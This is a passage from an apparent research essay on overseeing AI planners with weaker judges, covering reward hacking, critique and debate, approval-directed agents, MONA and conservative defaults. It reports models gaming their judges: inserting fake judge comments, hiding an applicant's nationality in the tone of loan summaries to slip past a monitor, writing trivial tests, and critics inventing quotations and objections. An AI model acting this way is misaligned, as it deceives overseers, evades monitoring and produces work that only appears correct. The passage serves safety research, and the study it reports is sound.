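exposure = (how often the model produces a pattern) × (how often the judge wrongly accepts it)

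Suppose a model writes 256 responses per training step. A pattern that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about six undeserved rewards per step. Another pattern that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of responses earns less than one. The model should learn the first pattern sooner, even though the second fools the judge more reliably.

The researchers tested 14 kinds of response that contain no mathematical work but that some judges mark as correct. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model produced these unprompted only 19 times in about 175,000 responses, so they first trained it on examples to make the patterns more common. In 12 of 36 main runs, the model went on to exploit the judge. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of them. In six further runs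 with two planted patterns, the model again exploited the pattern with the higher exposure first every time.

A judge's accuracy on the model's usual answers could be a misleading guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge assessed 97.9% of these answers correctly and another 93.3%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the other in only one.

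Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training method compares eight responses to the same problem and reinforces those that do better than the rest. An empty response that gets the reward gains little on an easy problem, because most honest attempts get it too. On a hard problem, it may be the only response in the group that is rewarded. People would want a highly capable planner mainly for problems where good plans are rare, which is where training most strongly reinforces exploiting the judge.

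Finding the first flaw isn't enough, because a model may exploit another. In several runs, the model later switched from the first pattern to one that the judge accepted more often. When the researchers blocked the pattern a model had exploited, the model found another, taking 10 or 20 steps longer than it had taken to find the first. An audit of this kind also needs a list of known flaws and a way to count false approvals. For a plan that nobody can grade, the list will leave out flaws that nobody has thought of.

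### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

A system can adapt to its judge without changing its parameters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running agents that reviewed contracts, checked compliance with policies and assessed code. A second model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored best.

In one case, a judge compared the agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The rewriting model added stock phrases that the judge scored highly, and the score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding faulty clauses. In another case, a software error had labelled contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses. The loop counted the agent's correct warnings as mistakes and deleted the tax rules from its instructions. In a single evaluation, that wrong label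 would have produced one wrong score, but in the loop it made the agent less capable.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code by rewriting its scoring criteria. After four revisions, its exact agreement with the reference scores had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Asking the judge to give its reasons before the score, with the same criteria, raised agreement to 51.9%. Most of the reference scores came from another model that engineers had calibrated, so they are not a perfect standard.

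Wahi recommends letting fixed, mechanical checks overrule the judge. One check is a test case that no honest agent can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. The evidence is modest, since the test sets had 9 to 100 cases and the figures come from single runs. The checks also suit contracts and code better than plans for the countryside, because a program can confirm that an agent's output has the right format but not that a fungus will stay in its field.

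### Research plans and hidden checklists

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on ratings of actual plans. They had language models extract a research goal from each of a set of published papers, along with a checklist of ten things a good plan for that goal should include. A model with 30 billion parameters then wrote plans for the goals, and a frozen copy of it graded them. The reward depended mainly on the share of checklist items that a plan satisfied without breaking general guidelines, such as the one against overlooked flaws.

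The judge had an advantage over the planner, even though both started out as the same model, because the judge saw the checklist and the planner didn't. In one example, about half the items restated requirements from the goal, and the rest covered features the goal didn't mention. The judge only had to look for these features in the plan, which takes less skill than thinking of them.

Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the goals. They also approved 84% of the checklist items. On medical papers and recent preprints in other fields, panels of leading models rated the trained planners' work 12% to 22% higher in relative terms.

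Early in the project, training made the plans much longer. A longer plan is likely to satisfy more items, and language models tend to favour length anyway. Goel and colleagues therefore set a strict limit on the length of the final plan. They could fix this problem because length is easy to see and measure.

Nobody carried out the plans to find out whether they worked. The researchers explain that this would be slow and expensive, and that trying flawed medical plans would be unethical. The experts therefore judged the plans only on paper, and experts had earlier overrated a language model's untested research ideas when judging them the same way. Their preference is still evidence that the plans they chose were better, because the reward did not come from the experts.

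The method depends on someone having already done the research and found out which controls are necessary and which problems arise. The checklist gives the judge some of that knowledge. For the wheat fungus, a checklist based on earlier disasters might well include testing wild plants. But if a plan is unlike anything people have tried, there is no finished study to draw the crucial item from.

### Rewarding a predicted result

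Another approach is to have a model predict what an experiment would show and use the prediction as the reward. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested such predictions on more than 2,600 records of experiments in developing language models. Giving the predictor knowledge from real experiments improved its ranking of untested changes, sometimes more than switching models or allowing more reasoning.

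In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a predictor of this kind in training. Their planner proposed changes to the way a small language model learns. Testing one change can take about 45 hours on an advanced chip, and training the planner would require rewards for about 25,600 proposals, so testing them all would cost over $16 million. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol used records of 100 real experiments to predict how much each proposal would help.

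The researchers expected training to favour proposals that the predictor overrated. So they paused training three times, actually ran some of the planner's highest-rated proposals, and added the results to the predictor's records. They also trained a second planner without these updates. To compare the two, they measured how often the predictor correctly ranked pairs of each planner's proposals, where guessing gives 50%.

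Without the updates, the predictor's accuracy fell from 72% early in training to 37% by the end. By then, the planner had moved towards proposals that the predictor ranked wrongly more often than correctly. With the updates, including a fourth round in this longer comparison, accuracy at the end was 61%.

For example, the predictor scored one proposed change between +0.7 and +1.25, meaning it should help, but the change scored −1.46 in a real run. Without updates, the change's share of the planner's proposals for one family of models grew from 30% to 79%. With updates, the first update included the bad result, and the share fell to 8%.

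The finished planner did well in real tests on tasks it had not trained on. Its proposals for standard language models made the model worse 39% of the time, but on average they improved results by more than twice as much as GPT-6 Sol's. When Lin and colleagues ran randomly chosen proposals instead of the highest-rated ones, the average gain fell by over a third.

This is probably the best available answer to overoptimization, but it requires carrying out the plans that the predictor is most likely to have overrated. That is cheap and harmless for language-model experiments. A run costs around $640 at the prices in the paper, the result arrives in time to correct the next stage of training, and a bad proposal produces a small model that nobody has to use. To do the same for the fungus, people would have to release the varieties the judge rated highest and record which ones destroyed the grasslands.

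Smaller trials could supply part of the correction. Greenhouse tests would show whether a fungus infects particular grasses, and adding those results to the predictor's records should make it better at spotting similar fungi. But if only greenhouse results correct the predictions, training a planner on them will reward it for choosing fungi that look safe in greenhouses. Some of those fungi will be safe, but others will cause harm only after several seasons, or on plants that nobody tested.

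Real results also correct errors only in what people measure, which in these experiments was how well the small model predicted text. A change that improved its predictions but made it less safe would have counted as a success in every round.

### From mathematics to plans with hidden effects

The basic process doesn't depend on mathematics. If a planner occasionally writes a plan that the judge overrates, the reward makes similar plans more likely. Plans may be easier to exploit than sums in one respect. Lyu and colleagues had to plant their patterns because the model almost never produced them, but a planner can leave out a side effect without behaving unusually. Suppose 30% of a planner's proposals omit a serious side effect and the judge approves 80% of those. With 256 proposals per step, the planner would receive about 61 undeserved rewards, while the lowest exposure that led to exploitation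 in the main runs was about 2 per step. The figure of 2 comes from one small model, so the comparison is only rough.

Good values in the judge can increase the reward for omitting a harm. Suppose a judge marks plans down for harming wild grasses. A plan that discloses that the fungus will reach them will score lower than one that leaves this out, if the judge doesn't consider the grasses when reading the second plan. Training then rewards the omission, whether or not the planner intends to conceal anything. A judge that reliably worked out the missing effect, or rejected plans that didn't address it, would remove this incentive.

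The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over, because most of the trained models were small and many of the judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. Stronger judges that reason first should approve fewer bad plans, but they can still be fooled. Wang cites a 2026 study in which models trained by reasoning judges also scored well with a separate, trusted judge, partly because they had learned to write answers that fooled both.

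It is also unclear how much a more capable planner would change the results. Gao and colleagues found that the planner's size had little effect, but Wang cites earlier work in which more capable agents exploited badly specified rewards more, and the increase was sometimes sudden. None of these experiments trained a leading model against a much weaker judge on plans with large unstated consequences.

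Researchers could run that experiment in a simulated world they can reset, such as a strategy game, but it would cover only the kinds of damage the simulation can represent.

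## Can critics or debate help a weaker judge?

A second model could help a judge by pointing out flaws that the judge would never have found alone but may still recognise. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes a large change to a company's software. An opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model traces through the function to defend it, the opponent disputes a step that calls a library, and the model cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the company runs a different version of the library. Someone who could never have reviewed the whole change can settle the argument by looking up the version.

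### Critique, consultancy and debate

The simplest arrangement is a single critique. The planner writes a plan or an answer. A second model, the *critic*, looks for flaws and says whether it agrees with the planner, and why. The judge reads the problem, the plan or answer, and the critique, then gives a verdict.

In *consultancy*, the planner argues unopposed for an answer, sometimes over several rounds in which the judge can ask questions, and then the judge decides. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a comparison, to find out how well a judge does after hearing only one side. Some assign the planner an answer, so that it has to defend the wrong one half the time. In "open" consultancy, the planner chooses which answer to defend.

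In debate, two models argue for opposite verdicts. Each writes an opening argument, then they reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds. They can usually reason in private first, but the judge sees only their arguments before it picks a winner. If developers use debate for training, the winner gets the reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They hoped lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so debaters would do best by telling the truth.

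### When the judge can already see the evidence

Some early successes came from reading tests in which the debaters could see a story and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes one such experiment, in which debaters trained against copies of themselves. But almost any relevant quotation will help a judge that can't see the story, so these tests provide little evidence about whether arguments help a judge reason.

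Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested questions on which the judge had the same information as the debaters, including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy with assigned answers, but it was hardly better than letting a weaker judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro had no clear gain, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse. On the reading tests, even weak judges did best when they could read the article.

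Debate had a clearer advantage when the stronger model chose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, with no opponent, the model convinced the judge about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected far more of the model's wrong answers and somewhat more of its right ones. This is probably a good tradeoff for a judge that rewards or approves plans.

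These models are now old, and nobody had trained them to debate. Still, the results suggest that adding an opponent doesn't necessarily help a judge that can already see all the information.

### A critic that knows more than the judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, again with nothing hidden from the judge. The planner wrote a solution, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with it. They then argued before a weaker model, which judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this with open consultancy, in which the planner argued for its solution without a critic.

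The researchers averaged two F1 scores for each judge, one for identifying correct solutions and one for identifying incorrect ones, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything. The gains below are in points out of 100. The last column gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the solution or argument for itself, with consultancy listed first and debate second.

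| Planner and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

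The last two changes in score could be due to chance. The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the size of the benefit depends partly on how the instructions are worded.

In the three pairs that benefited, debate cut the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. The judge rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Reducing false approvals is more useful than reducing false rejections if the planner is trained on the judge's verdicts, because a false approval rewards the planner for a mistake.

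Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was clearly better at this than the judge reading the solution alone. In the other two, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic in the weakest pair was only 0.7 points better. The planner's model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairs, so that advantage did not predict where debate would help.

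The judge also has to check what the critic says. If a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through the program with that input. The judges that benefited nearly always made this kind of check. The other two often just summarised what each side had said, and they checked less when a critic was present than when there was none. Perhaps they deferred to the critic.

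This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it. In the same three pairs, the critic was better and the judge checked its claims, so this experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Those pairs also used the most capable models.

The judge's score after a full debate was statistically indistinguishable from its score after seeing only the solution and the critic's opening statement, and the two verdicts agreed in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit there came from an independent check and not just from more text. For a developer who wants a better verdict on a single answer, one good critique seems nearly as useful as a debate and costs less.

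### Looking for agreement instead of a winner

A debater gains by persuading the judge, even when it should concede. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had two models try to resolve their disagreement. Each model reads the other's argument and looks for the "crux", the premise or step behind their disagreement. It then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The models stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker judge reads the discussion and answers the question.

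The researchers used 620 expert-level questions on which exactly one of the two models had started with the right answer. The weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time after a discussion of this kind, compared with 49.2% after a debate. They were right 57.0% of the time when they read independent arguments from both models, and 19.6% of the time when they answered alone.

The judges contributed very little to the collaboration results. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the two models reached agreement on 607 questions, and the judge adopted their answer on 605. Before any discussion, the stronger model in each pair had been right 64.6% of the time on average, so a judge told which model was stronger could have done slightly better by using that model's initial answers. With more capable judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration.

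The procedure assumes that both models are honestly trying to find the right answer. Even then, they sometimes persuaded each other of a wrong one, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap". A judge that accepts nearly every answer the models agree on doesn't prevent this. The experiment also left out every question on which both models started with the same wrong answer. If neither model thinks of the wild grasses, for example, they have no disagreement to resolve.

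### Training against an opponent

A critic might be more valuable during training, when the planner has many chances to find the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and "reward hacking" here means learning to exploit the judge. The researchers trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, as both planner and critic on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and never saw the correct answers. It voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the planner, the planner's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

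Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the planner's accuracy rose and then fell. The planner learned to insert fake comments from the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments of this kind. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the planner's accuracy remained near its peak.

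Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The researchers rightly care more about the lack of a decline, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so won't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them in a similar way. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the planner's accuracy rose while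 the critic fooled the judge with spurious objections.

The researchers told some critics to confirm correct solutions and to object only to serious flaws. But the critics received more reward when the planner lost, so by late in training they rarely conceded anything and often quibbled over the wording of the problem. The pressure to win could also be helpful. Planners told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction, because correct answers were easier to defend. This is only a mild test of whether that pressure can correct a model, since one that has learned a bad goal may be much harder to correct than one following a bad instruction.

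When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic began to make up quotations and errors. With this weaker judge, letting the planner reply improved both the verdicts and the planner's accuracy. Replies had made no difference with the ordinary judge, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

It is unclear whether the critic needs to keep learning too. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied this by selecting among samples instead of training. For each problem, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. On programming problems, favouring the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique countered this drop, and favouring the most damaging critiques gave no measurable further benefit. The main analysis covered only 28 problems, too few to rule out a small effect.

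In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary training runs, by contrast, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. These results may be compatible, because a fixed critic could be good enough to choose among solutions a planner already writes but stop helping once the planner has had thousands of attempts to adapt to it.

### When both sides know there is a flaw but cannot find it

A critic can help only if it can point to the flaw. Suppose a planner claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two different large primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both sides know the claim is false. The planner defends it by dividing the possible divisors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claiming, for each range, that it contains no divisor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. To show which one is false, the critic would have to find the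 divisor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time if the primes are large enough.

The critic can only guess a range, and the planner can then divide that range into ten smaller ones. The chance of guessing correctly five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. Beth Barnes described this as the *obfuscated arguments problem* in 2020, after such arguments had appeared in early experiments with debate. A planner could defend the wheat fungus in the same way, by making a thousand technical claims, one of which is wrong. An experienced ecologist might strongly doubt the conclusion but be unable to say which claim is wrong.

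Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. They call the planner's side the prover and the opponent the estimator, and the two proceed as follows:

1. The prover states a claim and breaks it into a few subclaims that would establish it.
2. The estimator says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. The prover chooses one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
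4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge directly.

At each stage, the prover gets a reward for correctly identifying whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, and a bigger error brings a bigger reward. An error is a mismatch between that probability and the ones the estimator gives later or, in the final stage, the person's verdict.

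In the example of the large number, the estimator can hold that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a divisor and assign each "no divisor" claim a 90% chance of being true. This rejects the planner's conclusion without locating the divisor. Suppose the prover picks a range and says that 90% is too low, and somebody checks. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1, but the other time it is false and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the prover can't expect to gain from a flaw that it has hidden but can't locate itself.

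Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match a dishonest prover on average without using much more computation than the prover. The computation needed grows very fast with the number of subclaims at each stage, so each stage can have only a few. The result also concerns average rewards over many questions, so it means that training should favour correct answers but does not guarantee the right verdict on any particular question.

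For an honest prover to win, it must be able to answer all the subclaims that it uses, and its argument must be *stable*. This means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, where ρ is a fairly small number. (An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The version of July 2026 corrects this.)

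Suppose two-thirds of a drug's trials find that it works, and someone concludes that most trials support it. A quarter of the favourable trials would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ is 4. Now suppose a planner makes 1,000 claims, each that its fungus won't infect a particular wild plant, and concludes that the fungus is safe. If one claim is false and nobody knows which, each has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

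Many arguments that a plan causes no serious harm have this second form, because they must rule out one harm after another. The procedure will tend to reject them even when they are true, since it can't distinguish them from false arguments with the same form. This is safer than approving them all. An honest planner would need a different argument, such as several independent kinds of evidence that the fungus can't survive without wheat.

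There is little evidence yet on how this works in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained provers and estimators on questions about long passages and found that the procedure did not lead to truthful reasoning. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can find, and say that the models' size is not the whole explanation. But their models had about a billion parameters, which may be too few to break an argument into sensible parts. Their result is a reason not to rely on the theorem alone, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

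### What changes when the answer is a plan

A judge can often confirm an objection in mathematics or programming by working through it, but usually can't do that with an objection to a plan. If it takes the critic's word instead, it does what the unsuccessful judges did in Elasky and colleagues' experiment. A critic of plans may therefore be most useful when it proposes a test, such as growing a particular wild grass with the fungus in a greenhouse, because the result doesn't depend on who argued better.

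Without an answer key, it is also hard to know whether the critic is helping. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to check in advance, on the kind of task they care about, that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. Developers can observe whether a judge verifies claims about plans, but they can't measure whether the critic is better without plans whose effects they already know. If a critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of a planner's proposals, it may have found real dangers or learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues could distinguish these two cases in their training runs because they had the correct answers.

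A critic that gains whenever the planner loses also has a reason to object to everything. It can object to almost any biological plan by saying that the organism might spread, and this will sometimes be true. The judge then has to work out which objections are serious, and it may start to ignore objections in general. Arcadia Alignment noticed a related problem in critics that wrote without reasoning first. They often raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to distrust them.

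The critic's silence can be misleading too. Suppose that 10% of a planner's proposals conceal a serious harm, and that in tests the critic finds 80% of such harms and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing wrong with a new proposal, the chance of a serious harm falls to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

But if the critic would find only 10% of harms of an unfamiliar kind, the chance that the plan is harmful is still about 9.1%. Somebody who relied on the test results would underestimate that risk by a factor of about four. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the critics endorsed wrong solutions more often than they invented flaws in correct ones. The judges that benefited from debate ended up about as accurate as their critics, so they had little defence when the critic missed something.

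How much a critic helps also depends on why the plan omits a harm. If the planner knew about the greenhouse result and left it out, a critic with access to the same records would gain by revealing it. Debate should work best in this case, because it is much harder to hide something from an equally capable opponent than from a weak judge. A second copy of the planner makes a good critic here, since it probably knows whatever the planner knows.

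A second copy of the planner is less likely to help if the planner never thought of the wild grasses, since similar models tend to share mistakes. Elasky and colleagues and the DeepMind researchers each used one model for both roles, and this worked on problems where anyone who checks carefully can see the flaw. It may work much less well when the flaw is a consequence that the plan doesn't mention. A critic from another developer, or one with access to ecological records that the planner never used, would be more likely to notice something the planner missed. It might still be a worse critic overall if it is much less capable than the planner.

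Researchers could test whether an unrelated critic finds harms that a copy of the planner misses. They would take plans for real interventions whose side effects people discovered only later, remove any mention of those side effects, and count how often each critic names them. The discoveries would have to be more recent than the critics' training data, since otherwise a critic might remember a harm instead of foreseeing it. The test could include only harms that somebody has since noticed.

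## Can a plan be approved safely without foreseeing all its consequences?

Developers use critics and debate to help a judge notice more about a plan. Other designs try to depend less on what the judge notices. The planner might take only steps that the judge can recognise as good in advance, or a correction might pull decisions back towards an option known to be safe. A program might also check the plan against written rules or a model of the world. None of these designs requires anyone to predict everything a plan will do, but each depends on somebody getting something else right, such as the rules or the model of the world, and each rejects some plans that would have gone well.

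### Approving one action at a time

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed agents that choose the actions they predict a person would approve of, instead of pursuing a goal. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* gives a shorter version, in which the agent picks whatever its operator would consider a good action "upon reflection".

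Christiano accepts that if Arthur plays chess this way, it makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. An action has to look good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how good the actions can be. This limit also makes the design safer, because Arthur has no reason to carry out a plan whose point only Arthur can see.

This limit may be less strict than it sounds. Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so Arthur can estimate how Hugh would rate a split-second choice if he had hours to think, with computers and assistants to help. Hugh can also rate very small choices, such as which line of play Arthur should examine next in a chess game. Billions of sensible small choices could make Arthur a far stronger chess player than Hugh. Arthur could then help Hugh oversee a more capable successor, although each step in such a chain adds another chance of failure.

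Christiano also expects failures of this design to be mild. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, the agent will be aimless, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal would work against its users. That seems right for an overseer who is careless about everything. But an overseer who considers the wheat carefully and overlooks the grasses would rate the fungus highly, and Arthur would release it competently.

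The way Hugh rates actions also affects which risks Arthur takes. Suppose Arthur thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for a detour, so it drives across. If Hugh instead gave −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating for crossing would be 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, and Arthur would take the detour. A planner that predicts a judge's verdicts will take the same gamble if the judge can only say yes or no, because a catastrophic plan then gets the same rating as one with a trivial flaw.

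Turner's objection to agents that aim for a grade applies here. In one reader's version, Arthur simulates Hugh's reaction to every possible sequence of actions and finds one whose description brainwashes Hugh into approving. Searching over single actions makes this less likely. Christiano's fuller answer is that Hugh's approval should also govern Arthur's thinking. Hugh would give a low rating to a search for words that would trick him, so Arthur wouldn't run one. The reader thought that this only moved Hugh's errors from judging actions to judging the steps in Arthur's thinking. Whether Christiano's answer does more than that depends on whether Hugh can tell a search for good plans from a search for persuasive ones, which requires him to understand Arthur's reasoning as well as its proposals.

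In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator in a certain way and defends the proposal with an argument from physics that people can't understand. They can approve the plan and see what happens, or they can refuse because they don't understand it, which means "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

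### Rewarding a step before its results are known

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a planner in situation s learns to take the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

MONA removes the later rewards and puts the judge's own expectation in their place:

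rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward for the step, and rᴬ is the judge's estimate of how much the step will help with everything that follows. The judge must give this estimate without seeing what the step led to.

Suppose a planner first decides which plants to test and then proposes a fungus. The judge gives a broad test 0.9 and a narrow one 0.8. After a narrow test, the planner can propose a vigorous fungus that earns 1.0, but after a broad one, the best it can propose earns 0.6. Ordinary training adds the scores for both steps, so it favours the narrow test (0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8) over the broad one (0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5). MONA compares only the scores for the tests themselves, so it favours the broad one. The judge doesn't have to suspect that the planner might rig the test, because the fungus's score no longer rewards the planner for doing so.

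In one of the paper's experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first summarised invented loan applications, while a second model penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The first model then accepted or rejected each loan using only its own summary. A decision scored 1 if it matched the answer key and −1 if it didn't. The researchers built the key to agree with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with nationality every time, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

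The model with ordinary training scored well above 0.4 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. A Welsh teacher with an income barely above her expenses got a neutral account of her finances, while an English teacher with identical figures got one that emphasized her "extremely low disposable income". When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the swap did not change its score. Both models had the same rewards and the same monitor, which detected no problem in either case.

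In another experiment, a model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. When asked to sort a list, the ordinarily trained model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote more varied tests and a program that sorted the list. Its measured reward was lower, but it did better on a separate set of good tests.

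Two of the experiments used two-step tasks and a model that is now old, and a third used a small grid with movable boxes. They show that the mechanism works but provide little evidence about how it would scale. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still notice and correct most such exploits.

### What the judge can appreciate in advance

MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the approval. In one variation, the researchers had a separate, fixed model make the loan decision and based approval on how that decision turned out. The planner soon learned to write summaries whose tone steered that model, and the exploit came back.

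This conflicts with one of the best ways to help a judge. Simulated outcomes greatly improved Jev's decisions, but if developers reward a planner for its simulated outcomes, they restore much of the incentive that MONA removes. A better forecaster can cause the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine asking a prediction market how useful each loan summary will be. Traders might spot the nationality hidden in a summary, correctly predict a high score and bid the summary up without saying why. A judge that gives approval therefore has to assess whether a step is a good idea rather than whether it will score well.

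Keeping results out also limits what the planner can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, move 37 of their second game, that top players at first thought was a blunder. Ordinary training can teach such a move because games that include it end in wins. Under MONA, an expert would have had to rate the move before anyone knew the result, and would have rated it badly, so training would have discouraged it. A planner trained this way can still surpass its judge by finding moves that the judge would not have thought of but recognises as good when it sees them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly values the position the judge would inherit after each step, the planner, which always picks the highest-rated step, does at least as well as the judge would alone.

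Suppose a fungus would cure the wheat and die harmlessly each winter, but no living biologist would find the reasons convincing. A planner trained with MONA would never learn to propose it. The researchers accept this limitation because MONA also keeps the planner from learning harmful strategies that are equally baffling. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which kind of strategy is more common and how bad the harmful ones are. Most people would probably accept losing a wheat treatment, but they might hesitate to give up a cure for cancer.

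MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit inside one step. In the programming task, for instance, a model could write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Leaving a greenhouse result out of a plan's description is also a single step. MONA also doesn't stop a planner from exploiting the judge for other reasons, such as a habit it learned before this training began.

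Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that it can't do unacceptable damage by itself and that the judge can evaluate it accurately. People can divide the work before a release into many such steps, including greenhouse tests and computer models. The release itself is hard to divide, because if the spores travel, a trial in one small field could amount to treating the whole region.

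A series of individually acceptable steps can also lead to an outcome that nobody would have chosen. A judge might approve letting an AI system decide parking disputes, then small claims, then appeals, finding each transfer a modest extension of the last. MONA doesn't reward the planner for aiming at that result from the start, but it also doesn't ensure that the judge notices where the series is heading.

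### Staying close to a safe default

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use several weak judges and a default action, a₀, that people are willing to treat as safe, such as doing nothing. The planner gives each plan a a score U(a) for how good it thinks the plan is. Each judge i gives its own score qᵢ(a). The penalty is the total amount by which the judges' scores for the plan differ from their scores for the default:

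Δ(a) = Σ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

The system then carries out the plan with the highest value of

U(a) − λΔ(a)

The number λ sets how cautious the system is. When λ is zero, the judges' ratings have no effect, and when it is high enough, the system always chooses the default. The penalty counts differences in either direction, so a plan that the judges rate much higher than doing nothing is also penalized. This feature comes from earlier work on avoiding side effects and rests on the theory that actions which change many things at once are risky even when nobody can name the harm.

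The calibration step sets λ from experience. After each decision, somebody reports a loss ℓ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and the system updates

λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

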